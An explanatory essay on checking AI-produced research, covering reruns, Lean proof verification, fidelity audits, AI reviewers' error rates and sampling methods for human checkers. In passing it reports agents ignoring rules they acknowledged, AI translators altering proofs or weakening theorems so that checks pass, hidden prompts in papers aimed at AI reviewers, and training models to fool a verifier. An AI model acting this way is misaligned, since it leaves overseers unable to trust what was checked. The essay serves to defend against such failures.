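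The library also found all 553 errors that the researchers planted in results tables, while two AI judges with the same evidence found 342 and 319. ARATest raised no false alarms on 19 correct examples, but with so few, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. It also had an advantage because the researchers had designed its types of test using claims from these same records.

A "holds" verdict from ARATest doesn't show that an experiment tests its stated question. If the library's agent declares that the new page gets more clicks than the old one, ARATest will confirm it, but the library still won't know how the new page affects loans.

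ARATest can go further by having an agent rerun the original code. The agent first tries to reproduce the published result and stops if it can't. If it succeeds, it changes one thing, such as the random seed, the order of the data or a single setting, to see whether the result still holds. In six such tests on the code of two published papers, the result held in four. The other two revealed behaviour that the published tables could not have shown, but both verdicts were inconclusive under the rules set beforehand.

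One of these reruns, testing the method on data that contain no effect, is useful even without the software. A checker can randomly shuffle the answers in the test data, so that they no longer relate to the questions, and run the whole experiment again. If the method still scores well above chance, something is wrong with the data or the scoring. The checker should confirm that the answers were actually shuffled, because a rerun that changed nothing will also look normal.

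### Trying to refute the claim, and fixing the plan first

Agents can produce supporting analyses so easily that one more adds little evidence for a claim. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should look for ways a claim could fail, and that a result is incomplete without the strongest attempt to refute it. They say that such attempts used to take too much time, but that agents can now try to refute an analysis as easily as they can write one.

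In the library example, a good way to test whether the search page caused the rise in loans is to count loans to readers who never use it. If those loans rose as much as loans to other readers, the page probably didn't cause the rise.

To show how easily agents find what they are asked for, Fa and Culjak gave two of them the same American health survey. They asked one to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show that there is no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both produced the result they were asked for. The first agent found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 units of vitamin D (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second found that scores were 0.0005 points higher for every extra unit (interval −0.0050 to +0.0060).

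The two agents' estimates are compatible once they are in the same units, although their written conclusions conflict and Fa and Culjak present them that way. Per 10 units, the second agent's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first one reported.

The main difficulty with the proposal is also that an agent told to refute a claim can appear to do so with a sufficiently vague analysis, even if the claim is true. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did something similar without being told to: they dropped promising hypotheses after tests that were too small to settle them. A checker should therefore ask how large an effect each refutation could have detected.

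Fa and Culjak cite POPPER (Huang et al., 2025), a system that controls for the opposite error. It puts a hypothesis through a series of tests and combines the results to limit the chance of accepting a false one. It did about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates in a fraction of the time. But it only reanalyses existing databases. In one failure the paper reports, it treated a statistical link in one kind of blood cell as evidence that a gene was being regulated. Ruling out that sort of mistake usually requires a new experiment.

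Fixing the plan before the first run, like freezing a list of claims, leaves less room to search for a welcome answer in either direction. The plan should name the measure, the comparison, the number of variants and the result that would count as failure. Naming a single variant removes the 1.5-point gain from picking the best of ten.

The arithmetic is sound, but there is little direct evidence that fixed plans improve research by agents. Fa and Culjak's demonstration didn't include a fixed plan. In the rerun by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result, but its experiments were too small to answer the question. The agent also has to follow the plan. Kirgis and colleagues set rules for how long their agents should explore, and the agents acknowledged the rules and later ignored them. Following a plan strictly has a drawback too.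 In the two inconclusive reruns with ARATest, the tests turned up something unexpected that the rules gave no way to count, so settling the matter would take a new plan and a new run.

### Where an expert still has to judge

Someone with no knowledge of the subject can count the variants in a log, compare two versions of a program, or ask for a rerun on new data. But it takes knowledge of the subject to judge whether a metric captures what the experiment is meant to measure, whether a baseline is the strongest available alternative, or whether a negative result comes from a test that had a fair chance of succeeding.

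In the reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected, the agents' AI reviewers noticed the hand-picked traits, the circular measure and the home-made baseline. But they listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally serious. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to run a new experiment. The human graders picked out the faults that made repair pointless. Africa and Nguyen could do this because they had spent months on the same problems.

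Judging whether an idea is new takes the same kind of knowledge. Nguyen recognised that other researchers had already published the agent's proposed alarm, either as a complete method or as part of one. Only nine of the 24 systems in Ding and colleagues' survey report any way of checking novelty, although the two people who classified the systems agreed less often on this point than on whether a system's code was public.

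Expert time is the scarcest part of the review, so the producer should first send the six lines of the chain, with the number of variants and the reason for choosing each measure and baseline. An expert can often reject an experiment from those lines alone. For example, a librarian who reads "loans per visitor, August compared with September" will know, without opening the code, that the schools went back in September and that this could explain a difference.

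## What software and AI reviewers can check before a person does

Before an expert reviews a piece of work, software can recompute the numbers, run the tests and check formal proofs, so that the expert doesn't spend limited time on these checks. An AI reviewer, which is a language model asked to find faults, can also read the text and flag doubtful sentences, but its findings deserve less trust. A program that adds up a library's loans gives the right total for the file it reads every time it runs, while an AI reviewer gives an opinion that can be wrong and can change from one run to the next.

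### Checks with a dependable verdict

Eigner and colleagues sort checking tools by what their results establish. The table uses their categories and adds software tests.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a statistic in two programs | The number is right for those data and that plan | Whether the data, the exclusions and the test are the ones the text describes |
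| Running software tests | The code behaves as expected in the tested cases | Every other case |
| Symbolic algebra | A formula holds under the stated assumptions | The general claim, if the program tried only examples |
| Simulation | The result follows from the model as someone set it up | Whether the model and its settings are the ones stated |
| Proof assistant | The formal theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal theorem is the author's claim |

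For statistics, Eigner's procedure confirms that Python and R have read identical data, then runs the same analysis in both. Results from an exact formula must agree to one part in a million, and results found by successive approximation to one part in ten thousand. Rules fixed in advance, such as a 5% significance level, settle anything the plan leaves open. If the plan doesn't name a type of test, the agent runs two variants and reports both. Agreement between Python and R rules out most arithmetic errors, but it wouldn't reveal that the producer had left out the two weeks when a branch was closed.

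Software tests have the same limit. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2023 study of AI-written code, which made the tests in a standard benchmark more thorough. A substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct then failed. The old tests had run properly and given accurate results, but they covered too few cases.

### Proof assistants and OpenAI's manuscripts

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The author or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. In Lean, the best-known current system, a core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the kernel returns a yes or a no, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Lean rejects every invalid proof, however many the model submits.

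A checker has to look for two loopholes in a Lean proof: the keyword "sorry", which lets an author temporarily leave a step unproved, and any axioms the author has added. One command lists everything a proof depends on, so checking for both takes seconds.

OpenAI's October 2026 release is the largest test of this approach so far. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Retraction Watch lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation. Later accounts of the repository give 719 manuscripts, the total after the three withdrawals.

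About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results are a selection.

The 42% is an average, and coverage in a particular field can be much lower. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have let mathematicians start with the work that needed the least checking.

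Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), dated 29 November, still gives three withdrawals and about 42%. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. Nobody has yet reported a systematic count of the errors, so the three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only those found so far and are weak evidence of the total.

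### How an accepted proof can differ from the text

When a manuscript has a Lean proof, the checker still has to determine whether that proof establishes what the manuscript claims. In most of these projects, an AI system translates the written mathematics into Lean, and Lean's kernel checks the proof without access to the original text.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and this product is −1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only Lean's verdict would conclude that the written proof was right.

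Nothing rewarded the model for preserving the mistake. A typical AI translator revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, which rewards repairing or replacing the argument as much as translating it.

Their main example is OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth is a famous problem with a $1 million prize, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can break down. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the proof, according to the company's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

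One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives by using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, F. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, and so is weaker. The difference comes from the way each proof adds things up. Both split F into waves of different frequencies k. With m + 4 derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|) to the power m + 4. Taking m derivatives of the result uses up m of those powers, and a division in the middle of the argument uses up one more:

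(m + 4) − m − 1 = 3

In two dimensions, the sum over all waves stays finite if the remaining power is above 2, so a power of 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a power of 4, so it needs one more derivative of F. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch, in a bound on pressure, where both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen told the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*) that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the written argument still needs ordinary peer review.

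To find out whether a theorem is true, a checker only has to compare the formal statement, including its definitions, with the claim. The statement and definitions can fit on a page or two even when the proof is enormous, like the 13-million-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic that Bastounis and colleagues mention. Checking whether the written argument is right requires comparing it with the formal proof step by step, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

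Formal statements can also be wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Members of the Lean community then looked at some of the files. One wrote that Meta's paper claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but that he could not find one without a fatal error. These are comments from a discussion forum, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI models, and those models missed the errors.

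The formal statement can also match the manuscript while the announcement claims more than either. In late October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem accepts this form only if the proof also establishes further properties. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes the physicists' assessments as mostly checks that the Lean code matches the claims stated in words. This is one hostile critic's reading. If it is right, the assessments could all be correct and newspaper readers would still be wrong about what was proved.

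### Why no program can settle every case

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every text, whether its Lean version matches it.

Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark means something only if such an n exists. No such n exists for the equation x + y = n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation into Lean therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though the n in the textbook doesn't exist.

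A faithful translator would have to detect that n doesn't exist and refuse. That is easy for this equation, but work on a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900 implies that no program can do it for all polynomial equations. The task is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can do that in every case.

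The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't show how often a good one will fail on ordinary papers. It also doesn't show that people would do better than software, since a mathematician can't solve every such equation either. Eigner and colleagues take it as a reason to keep a person in the process. I think a better reason is that many mismatches come from ambiguous wording, and only the person who wrote or adopted the claim can decide what it means.

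Software can still look for common mismatches. *AIProver* (2026) has an AI model match each clause of the English theorem to the part of the formal statement that expresses it. The model then checks the formal statement for anything that isn't in the English, such as an extra assumption. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) uses an AI judge that must quote the source text and answer pass, fail or unknown. Among other traps, the judge looks for subtraction of natural numbers. Natural numbers can't go below zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 gives 0 instead of −2.

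A simple precaution is to prevent the AI system from changing the theorem statements it is asked to prove. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends storing the statements in a separate folder and using two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to confirm that each finished proof proves the stored statement. An agent that weakens a theorem to make it provable then fails the check. A person still has to read the stored statements once.

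### A fidelity audit, step by step

Eigner and colleagues turned these ideas into an audit of whether each check addressed the claim as stated. For example, suppose an author writes that "x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)²", and an agent delivers a Lean proof.

The audit starts from a frozen target, which records the author's words, the objects (real numbers x), the condition (x ≥ −1), the conclusion, and whether the author's argument needs checking as well as the result. The auditor, which can be an AI system, sees only this target, the source and the finished artefacts. It doesn't see the notes of the agent that built the artefacts, because they could lead it to the same misunderstanding. It works out independently which artefact checks which claim, then compares its list with the builder's.

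The mechanical checks come next. They cover features that can make a correct verdict mean less than it seems to. In a Lean proof, these features are unproved steps, added axioms and default values like the 0 above. In statistics, they are the choice of data, the exclusions and any correction for running many tests.

The auditor then translates each artefact literally back into a sentence. If the Lean theorem began "for every natural number x", this read-back would include that restriction, and anyone could see that it didn't match the author's claim, which covered all real numbers from −1 upwards. In their trial, the read-back exposed an unchecked step in a proof that 6 divides n³ − n. MATLAB, a mathematical program, could not prove the claim directly, so the agent wrote n as 6k + r and had MATLAB check the six possible remainders r. The reduction to six cases appeared only in a code comment,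 so MATLAB never checked it. The reduction is correct, but a similar unchecked step in another proof might not be.

A read-back can be unfaithful, so the auditor also changes one thing at a time and reruns the check. For the polynomial, it could replace −1 with −2. This makes the claim false, because the expression equals −9 at x = −2, so the proof should fail. If it still passes, it was proving a different claim. The change must make the claim false. Raising the limit from −1 to 0 would leave it true, so the auditor would learn nothing from a pass. The same method works on the library's loans. If someone doubles the loans in one branch's file and the reported rise stays at 12%, the script is not using that file.

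The auditor logs every mismatch and proposes one of five verdicts for each claim.

| Verdict | Meaning | In the polynomial example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | The Lean theorem covers only natural numbers |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether they match | The text doesn't say what kind of number x is |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed, and the gaps are on record | Lean rejects the author's argument |
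| Proof changed | The claim holds, by a different argument | Lean accepts a proof with the corrected factors |
| Faithful | The checks found no difference | The author had the right factors and the proof uses them |

When more than one of these applies, the claim gets the one nearest the top. A changed statement ranks as the worst, worse even than a failed proof, because readers will mistake it for an answer to the author's question.

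People make decisions at four points. Before the run, they state the claims, what would count as success, and any interpretation that the software must not choose. After the tools run, they review how the software interpreted the ambiguous claims. After the audit, they decide for each mismatch whether to try again, accept it with a label, change the claim openly, or stop. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts and decide what to change in the paper. A serious mismatch, such as a changed statement, halts the audit until someone decides how to handle it.

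When there are hundreds of claims, a person can also use the records to decide which to check first. A claim should be checked early if it has two possible readings, if the tools give different results, or if the read-back matches only in part. A claim can wait if every tool proved it and the read-back matches exactly. But if every tool misread a claim in the same way, the records won't reveal the error.

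All this is still a proposal, because the trial on two claims stopped before the audit. Eigner and colleagues say the next step is to run tests with known answers. The read-back and the single changes are easy enough to try anyway.

### What AI reviewers add, and how often they are wrong

Most claims in a report or a code review have no formal version, so only an AI reviewer can help check them automatically. Some companies, including the software firm that doubled its output of pull requests, now use an AI reviewer on most code changes.

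The largest study of the effects so far is *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, which covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. The projects moved from human review to review with language models and then with AI agents. Agent involvement was associated with faster decisions both in projects that adopted AI gradually and in those that moved quickly to agents, especially when an agent began the review or several agents took part. However, review quality did not improve correspondingly.

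These are associations, and projects may send agents the easy changes first. Faster decisions are a gain if their quality stays the same, but people also decide faster when they have stopped checking the changes.

What a reviewer's flags are worth depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. It flags 40 false claims and 95 correct ones, 135 in all, and misses 10. So only about 30% of its flags are right. In general,

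share of flags that are right = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of claims that are false, s the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the false alarm rate. If only 5 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same reviewer would catch 4 of them and still flag about 100 correct ones. One flag in 26 would be right, and most people would stop reading the flags within a week.

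The next table repeats the calculation using the earlier rates for Luo's AI auditor with the full project record and for GPT-6 Astra in Yang's claim-by-claim check.

| With 50 false claims in 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Luo's research auditor | 39 | 11 | 285 | 12% |
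| Yang's claim-by-claim check | 43 | 7 | 19 | about 70% |

The table can't show which method is better because the studies used different work and different models, but it does show how much the false alarm rate matters. Luo's auditor caught nearly as many errors as the reviewer in the example, but a person would have to look at 324 flags to find them.

The example reviewer would still be useful. At four minutes per claim, a person would need about 67 hours to check all 1,000 claims, but nine hours to check the 135 that the reviewer flagged. About ten of the 865 claims it passed are false, or 1.2%, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. Whether those ten errors are acceptable depends on what the reports are for.

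Adding a second reviewer can help, depending on how the person combines the two reviewers' flags. Suppose both have the rates in the example and make their mistakes independently. A person who checks every claim that either reviewer flagged will miss only 2 errors but has to check about 229 claims. Checking only the claims that both flagged reduces that to about 42, most of them real errors, but misses 18 errors.

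### Shared blind spots

That calculation assumes that the reviewers make errors independently, which may not hold. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it will tend to miss the same errors and add little.

The problem is worse when the reviewer resembles the producer, because the producer has already removed the errors that it can recognise. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a long report, of which 60 are slips and 40 come from misunderstanding a source. It rereads its work and fixes 50 of the slips, leaving 10 slips and 40 misunderstandings. If a second copy of the model then catches 90% of slips but only 10% of misunderstandings, it finds 9 slips and 4 misunderstandings, or 26% of the remaining errors. An unrelated reviewer that catches 80% of both kinds would find 40 of the 50. On the original mix of errors, the copy would catch 58%, so a team that relied on a test using that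 mix would expect more than twice the catch rate that it gets.

Agreement between AI reviewers is worth something when their likely errors are random, but very little when the text itself invites the error. In the study of ten models and their references, a reference was much more likely to be real if at least three models gave it, because separate models seldom invent the same title. But a misleading sentence can mislead all ten models in the same way. Eigner and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. They conclude that agreement between AI systems is never evidence that a check matches its claim, which goes slightly too far as a general rule for AI reviewers.

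Running the same AI reviewer several times has a similar limit. If it flags a claim in three runs out of five, its verdict depends partly on chance, and a person should check the claim. If all five verdicts agree, the reviewer is consistent, but it may be making the same mistake each time.

Producers can also tailor their writing to sway an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch has reported on published papers that contain prompts meant for AI reviewers. Subtler methods also work, as the AI judges that Advani tested were swayed by an agent's confident closing words. A submitter who can try the same reviewer in private can also keep rewording until it raises no objection, much as an AI translator keeps revising until Lean accepts the result. But an AI reviewer may eventually accept a false step, which Lean's kernel won't do however many attempts are made.

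An AI reviewer shouldn't be able to approve anything by itself. Showing it the claim and the evidence without the surrounding prose also helps, because persuasive writing is then less likely to sway it.

### Critics, debate and provers

Researchers were training models for this job well before companies used them in code review. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the kind of debate described earlier, with a person as the judge. They hoped that pointing out a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

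Carro and colleagues found weaker results, using very short debates and judges who often began with a false belief. Verified quotations may explain part of the difference, since they gave Khan's judges something to rely on no matter which debater was more eloquent. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, called a critic, to write critiques of code. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which is a good reason to have a person check the critic's output.

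Prover–verifier training aims to make a model's work easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. Sometimes they rewarded it for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and sometimes for wrong ones that fooled it. During training, the small model became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. The method also needs problems with known answers, and it isn't clear how to extend it to a report on libraries.

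### Asking for flags that a person can settle

An AI reviewer is most useful when each flag includes the exact place to check. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether the Navier–Stokes lemma matched its Lean version. In under four minutes, it gave the page of the paper, the lines of code and the discrepancy between m + 4 and m + 5, so they could check the flag without trusting the model.

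Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a contrasting case. A mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts, and it called one of the results "a serious hallucination" that needed a complete expert audit. That may be right, but the verdict as quoted doesn't identify a specific step to check, so an expert has to read the whole manuscript whether they believe the verdict or doubt it.

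A reviewer's instructions should therefore ask for the exact wording of the doubtful claim, the place in the evidence that conflicts with it, and the check that would settle the question. A person can leave flags without a location until last. If this cuts the time per flag from four minutes to one, the 135 flags in the example take two and a quarter hours instead of nine, which makes the false alarms much less of a burden. The ten errors the reviewer missed are still among the 865 claims it passed.

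## Deciding how much a person must still check

When an AI reviewer misses ten errors among the 865 claims it doesn't flag, someone has to read unflagged claims to find them. Reading all 865 takes about 58 hours at four minutes each, so most checkers have to choose which ones to read.

Suppose a city's library service receives 20 AI-assisted reports with 30 claims each, and one person has ten hours to check them. At four minutes per claim, that person can check 150 of the 600 claims. They should first check the claims that would do the most damage if wrong, then a random sample of the rest.

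### Sorting claims by harm

A claim can be serious because of what happens when someone acts on it. If a report gives the wrong opening year for a branch, the library prints a correction, but people could get hurt if it wrongly states that an upper floor can carry the new shelves. A claim that looks harmless can also matter because other conclusions depend on it. For example, the plan to change the search page at fourteen branches is based on the 12% rise in loans. To find such claims, the checker can assume that each claim in the report is false and see which recommendations would change.

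If 30 of the 600 claims are grave by either test, checking them thoroughly at eight minutes each takes four hours. That leaves six hours, enough to check 90 of the other 570 claims at the usual four minutes each.

The checker should sort the claims, or at least review the sorting, because a producer may rate the weakest claims as minor. The random sample also tests the sorting, so if it turns up a claim that belonged in the grave group, the checker should go through the list again.

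Clinical trials offer some evidence for this approach. Monitors used to compare every entry in a trial's database with the patients' records. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* describes an emerging consensus that this is an inefficient use of time and money and that some errors matter more than others. The monitors in that project still feared missing systematic errors, because tight budgets or a low risk rating limited how often they visited sites and how much they checked there. The paper therefore recommends additional off-site checks, such as verifying the data centrally.

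A later study, ADAMON, randomly assigned groups within clinical trials to extensive on-site monitoring or to monitoring adapted to each trial's risk. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* reports that the lighter monitoring was no worse by the study's standard. The study did not show that trials can safely do without site visits. In some trials, staff responded weakly to what the monitors found, so systematic problems continued. Similarly, a better way of choosing which AI claims to check won't help if nobody corrects the errors reviewers find.

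### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Claims checked, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

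If the library's 90 sampled claims are all correct, as many as 18 of the 570 could still be wrong. Lowering the bound on the error rate from 5% to 1% takes about five times the work, so it makes sense to check all of the most serious claims.

For more than about 30 claims, 3/n gives nearly the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect. The full formula also works for other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% bound, which is 7.5% for 59 clean claims.

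Once a batch is large, its exact size hardly matters. Finding no errors in 59 sampled claims gives an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate, whether the list has 6,000 claims or 60,000. Sampling saves much less work on a single report. If the report has 120 claims, checking 59 is about half the work, and the other 61 could still contain four errors. It is therefore better to pool reports that the same producer made in the same way.

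One error among the 59 claims raises the upper bound on the error rate from 5% to 7.8%. A checker who wants to allow for one error and still establish a rate below 5% must plan from the start to check 93 claims. The checker should also find out what caused the error, because the same cause, such as a misread table, may have produced others.

These bounds assume that the producer doesn't know which claims the checker will read. A producer who does know can correct only those 90, and the sample will contain no errors however many remain in the other 480. Predictable choices, such as the first claim on every page, have the same weakness. The producer should hand over a final list of claims before the checker picks claims from it at random.

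A checker who samples whole reports to save time can miss errors that cluster in one report. Suppose one of the 20 reports is wrong throughout, so that 5% of the 600 claims are false. A checker who reads three whole reports, or 90 claims, will miss the bad one 85% of the time. A checker who draws 90 claims at random from all 600 will miss all its errors less than 1% of the time. Even then, the average error rate can be low when one report is very bad, so the checker should take at least a few claims from each report.

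A clean sample is evidence only about errors the checker would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same warning about drug trials and advises asking how thorough the search for side effects was. If the checker misses 30% of errors, 59 clean claims put the upper bound on the error rate at about 7%, and lowering the bound to 5% takes 85.

### Measuring the checker with seeded errors

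A colleague can estimate the checker's miss rate by planting errors in the work. Suppose the checker finds 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%, and also finds 21 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as seeded ones, those 21 are about 70% of the total:

21 / 0.7 = 30

About nine real errors therefore remain. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 seeded errors. A checker who finds 14 of them could have a long-run detection rate anywhere between about 48% and 85%, so the total number of real errors could be anywhere from 25 to 44.

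It matters more that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Misspelt names and impossible dates are easy to plant but also easy to spot. If the checker finds 70% of the planted errors but only 35% of the real ones, finding 21 real errors means there are 60 in all, twice the estimate of 30.

The best seeds are copies of errors that earlier reviewers missed, such as a dropped condition, a percentage with the wrong base, or a real source that doesn't support the sentence. The colleague should match them to the surrounding text in style and detail, as the CSIRO researchers did with their wrong answers. The checker shouldn't know where the seeds are or how many there are. The colleague must keep a list of the seeds and remove every one before the work goes out.

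In the same exercise, the colleague can measure false alarms by including some claims that careful people have already confirmed and counting how many of these the checker rejects.

### Estimating errors from two checkers

Two people who check the same work separately can estimate the number of errors without planting any. Suppose one finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second checker found half of the first checker's 24 errors, so that person's 20 are probably about half of all the errors:

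24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Suppose two reviewers check the same work independently. One finds 24 errors and the other finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's errors, so those 20 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 40. Together they found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32, which leaves about eight undiscovered. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch and see how many turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software researchers adopted the method in 1992.

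The calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the checkers work independently. Suppose the work contains another 20 errors that neither person has the statistical knowledge to find. The three counts and the estimate of 40 stay the same, but the work contains 60 errors. Checkers who compare notes too early also make the estimate too low, because more errors end up on both lists. If one person concentrates on numbers and the other on citations, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate can be too high.

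In practice, capture-recapture estimates of how many faults remain after a software inspection tend to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to software work not fully meeting the method's assumptions, and they improved the estimates with a correction based on experience.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections under 48 sets of conditions, varying the skill of the inspectors and the difficulty of the defects. The most useful formula was Chapman's, which adjusts for small numbers:

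(24 + 1) × (20 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 = 39.4

The method was accurate when both inspectors were good and the defects were equally easy to find. In the seven settings where the inspectors were least likely to find the same defect, its typical estimate was between 57% and 93% too low. Two short lists with almost no overlap therefore don't show that few defects remain.

El-Emam and Laitenberger judged the formula by whether it led to the right decision about a second inspection. A team sets a target for the share of errors it wants to find and compares it with the estimated share it has found. In the example, the checkers found 32 of an estimated 40 errors, or 80%, so a team with a target of 70% would not inspect again. That is above the average for software inspections, which catch 57% of defects according to a literature review they cite.

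Sources disagree on whether two checkers are enough, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four. Few teams can spare four people for one report, so a sensible compromise is to use two and treat their estimate of the number of errors as a lower bound. If even that lower bound is too high, the work needs another review.

### Correcting AI judgements with a few human ones

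An AI reviewer can judge every claim in a batch, but its count of errors will be off if it misses some and wrongly flags others. A person who checks a random sample can measure how far off it is. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data in general. For an error rate, the estimate is

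AI's rate on the unsampled claims − (AI's rate on the sample − person's rate on the sample)

Suppose a person checks 200 claims drawn at random from 2,200 and finds 20 wrong, or 10%. The AI reviewer flagged 18 of those 20 and 4 correct claims, or 11% of the sample, which is one percentage point too high. It flagged 240 of the other 2,000 claims, or 12%. Subtracting the one-point excess gives a corrected estimate that 11% are wrong.

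The 95% margin of error depends on how much the AI's errors vary from claim to claim:

1.96 × √(variance of (AI − person) / 200 + variance of AI / 2,000)

The margin of error here is 2.8 points, so the error rate is probably between 8.2% and 13.8%. The person's 200 judgements alone give an estimate of 10% with a margin of 4.2 points. Narrowing that margin to 2.8 points would take about 445 human checks.

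A poor AI reviewer can make the result worse. If it had wrongly flagged 30 correct claims in the sample instead of 4, the margin would have been about 5.5 points, and the checker would have done better to ignore the AI. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the AI's judgements by a weight calculated from the data. The weight falls towards zero when those judgements are uninformative, so the result is essentially never worse than using the human judgements alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed weight the estimate is still right on average, even if the AI is biased.

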